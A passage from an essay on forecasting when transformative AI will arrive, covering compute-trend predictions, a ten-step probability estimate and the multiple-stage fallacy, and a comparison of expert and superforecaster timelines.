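They were right, since by July 2025 the trend would have required a training run about 900 times as large as the one xAI used for Grok 4. The trend had probably already broken when they wrote. According to *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, the compute used for the largest training run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after about ten doublings in the previous three years.

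Lohn and Musser thought AI could still advance, but researchers would have to rely less on compute and would probably turn to more specialised applications. OpenAI released ChatGPT ten months later, and the largest advances then came from general-purpose language models. Training compute for those models kept growing about fivefold a year, which was slower than in the 2010s but fast enough for rapid progress.

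In May 2025, the analyst Josh You made a narrower forecast in Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*: compute for reasoning training could not keep growing at its recent pace for long. OpenAI had used ten times as much of it for o3 as for o1, which it had released four months earlier. DeepSeek had used roughly 6 × 10^23 FLOP for the reasoning training of a model comparable to o1, while the largest training runs of any kind used a little over 10^26. At tenfold every four months, reasoning training would match the largest runs in about nine months. After that, it could grow only as fast as training compute as a whole, about fourfold a year.

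You wrote that progress in reasoning models might slow at that point, but that it might not if better data and algorithms caused most of the gains. The news coverage was less careful, and TechRepublic's *Innovations in AI Reasoning Models Will Slow Within 1 Year, Warns Analyst* (2025) presented the possible slowdown as a prediction.

You's forecast about compute came true within two months, when Grok 4's reinforcement learning used as much compute as its initial training. But capabilities did not then improve more slowly, and time horizons grew even faster than before.

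Forecasters who expected fast progress have also underestimated it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a forecast she made in January 2026, when the longest time horizon was about five hours. Her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. By March, METR estimated 12 hours for a new model, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. In November, the leading models reached about a working week, around the top of her range, with a month of the year left.

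These cases show that slower growth in one input doesn't necessarily slow AI progress, because developers can find better methods or shift compute to a more productive use. They are less informative about a slowdown after 2028. Lohn and Musser wrote when a large training run cost millions of dollars, so companies could still increase their budgets more than a thousandfold. Companies now spend hundreds of billions and can't repeat that increase.

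### Multiplying the chances

A much more pessimistic forecast came from Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). They asked when AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work at or below the cost of human labour, a higher standard than Karnofsky's. They listed ten things that would have to happen by 2043, and estimated the probability of each on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

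| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AI to learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running AI costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies invent and mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Companies massively expand the production of chips and power | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
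| AI itself doesn't cause a derailing delay | 90% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. None of the individual figures is absurd, and listing them makes the forecast easy to criticise in detail. It also guards against the common mistake of imagining one convincing path to transformative AI and forgetting how many things would have to go right.

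The usual objection is that people who divide an event into many steps tend to underestimate its probability. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015, for example, the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him about an even chance at each and arrived at roughly 2%, but Trump won the nomination. A candidate who survives the early stages has proved stronger than expected, so his chances at the later ones should be much better than even.

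The error can be large. Suppose there is an even chance that AI is an easier problem than it looks, and that each of five steps has a 90% chance of success if it is easy and a 10% chance if it is hard. Considered alone, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying the five gives 3%. But success at one step is evidence that the problem is easy, so the correct probabilities are 50%, 82%, 89%, 90% and 90%, which multiply to about 30%.

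Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew they needed conditional probabilities and said theirs were conditional. If so, multiplying them is valid, and a critic has to show that particular figures are too low. The 46% for expanding chip and power production seems low, because if researchers had already invented cheap AI that could do nearly any job, investors would have an enormous incentive to expand production. Such AI could also help design the robots.

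The 16% for cost has the largest effect on the result. On Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing power, a Blackwell rack already supplies one brain's worth of computing for less than a dollar an hour, though on his high estimate this costs about $69 an hour. If the cost step were certain, the total would rise from 0.4% to 2.5%. Leaving out the robot step as well would raise it to about 4%, and AI could perhaps pass Karnofsky's test without robots.

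The result is still low after two large changes. A critic has to raise most of the figures to get above 10%, since ten steps with an 80% chance each multiply to only 11%. Whether raising them is reasonable depends on how strongly success at one step makes success at the others more likely, which the forecaster has to judge under this method.

### Expert judgement

Recent forecasts by individuals and panels differ by about two decades. The dates in the table are medians, except for Dwarkesh Patel's, which is the date by which he expects the milestone:

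| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Early 2026 | A leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software | Mid-2028 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field | 2030 |
| Ege Erdil, researcher | November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |
| Panel of superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
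| Panel of experts | April–May 2026 | The same | 2050 |

The two panels come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over a few months or years. The institute asked both panels to assume the milestone would come this century. So someone who answered 2050 but saw a 20% chance that the milestone wouldn't come by 2100 would give it only a 40% chance of coming by 2050. Both panels answered before most of the year's mathematical breakthroughs.

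Those breakthroughs led Dwarkesh Patel to expect faster progress. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, he wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. His argument depends on success in mathematics carrying over to AI research, much of which is harder to check and requires slow experiments.

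Erdil remains more cautious. In a debate that Patel published two weeks later, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. But his median date for full automation is 2040, well before 2055–2060, when he had earlier expected US economic growth to pass 5% a year.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median also moved, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's next update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved its dates slightly earlier again. The group's milestone concerns only software and could arrive years before AI transforms the economy.

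A survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked about methods instead of dates. In its 2025 report *Future of AI Research*, 76% of the 475 respondents, most of them academics, thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence. A researcher could give that answer and still expect general intelligence within ten years, if developers find the missing methods, so the result is not a prediction that progress will stall, although many people take it as one. It is also unclear what counts as a current approach, because developers have added a great deal of reinforcement learning since the survey.

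### Why models and judgement disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from forecasters predicting different things. Whitfill and colleagues predict performance on software tasks that a computer can mostly check, while the Forecasting Research Institute's panels had to consider every desk job. Newsroom America reports that MIT Technology Review called how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to other work the central question. Someone who expects progress to carry over poorly can accept that time horizons will reach a month in 2027 and still expect AI to need another twenty years to outperform the best lawyers, managers and teachers.

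Models also leave out whatever their authors couldn't measure. The proportional rule has no term for a war, a ban, a financial crisis or a new method. A forecaster using judgement can take these into account, but people tend to expect the near future to resemble the recent past. Nearly all the revisions described here moved forecasts to earlier dates. If forecasters were using the evidence well, they would revise in both directions about equally often, so a long run in one direction suggests that they have been reacting too slowly.

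That inference has limits, because people are more likely to write about a change of mind when the news is dramatic, and the revisions aren't independent, since everyone was reacting to the same few models. Over a longer period, AI researchers have often been too optimistic. Herbert Simon's 1965 forecast, for example, was meant to come true by 1985 and still hasn't.

The models also differ, mainly on whether AI can replace scarce compute and researchers. Whitfill and colleagues assume that it can't replace compute, and get long delays. The AI Futures Project includes AI's contribution to its own development, and gets dates before 2030. A forecaster who is unsure which is right will give a date that neither model predicts. Suppose there is a 40% chance that AI accelerates its own development and becomes transformative by 2030, and a 60% chance that compute holds it back, making arrival equally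 likely in any year from 2030 to 2070. The median is then about 2037, although arrival by 2030 is much more likely than arrival in any particular later year.

Erdil's forecast has a similar shape. If his two milestones are roughly equivalent, he gives full automation a 20% chance of arriving in the two years before 2029 and another 30% in the eleven years from then until 2040, or about 10 percentage points a year at first and then less than 3. His median is ten years later than the date Dwarkesh Patel expects, but he too thinks full automation is much more likely in the next two years than in any two years of the 2030s.
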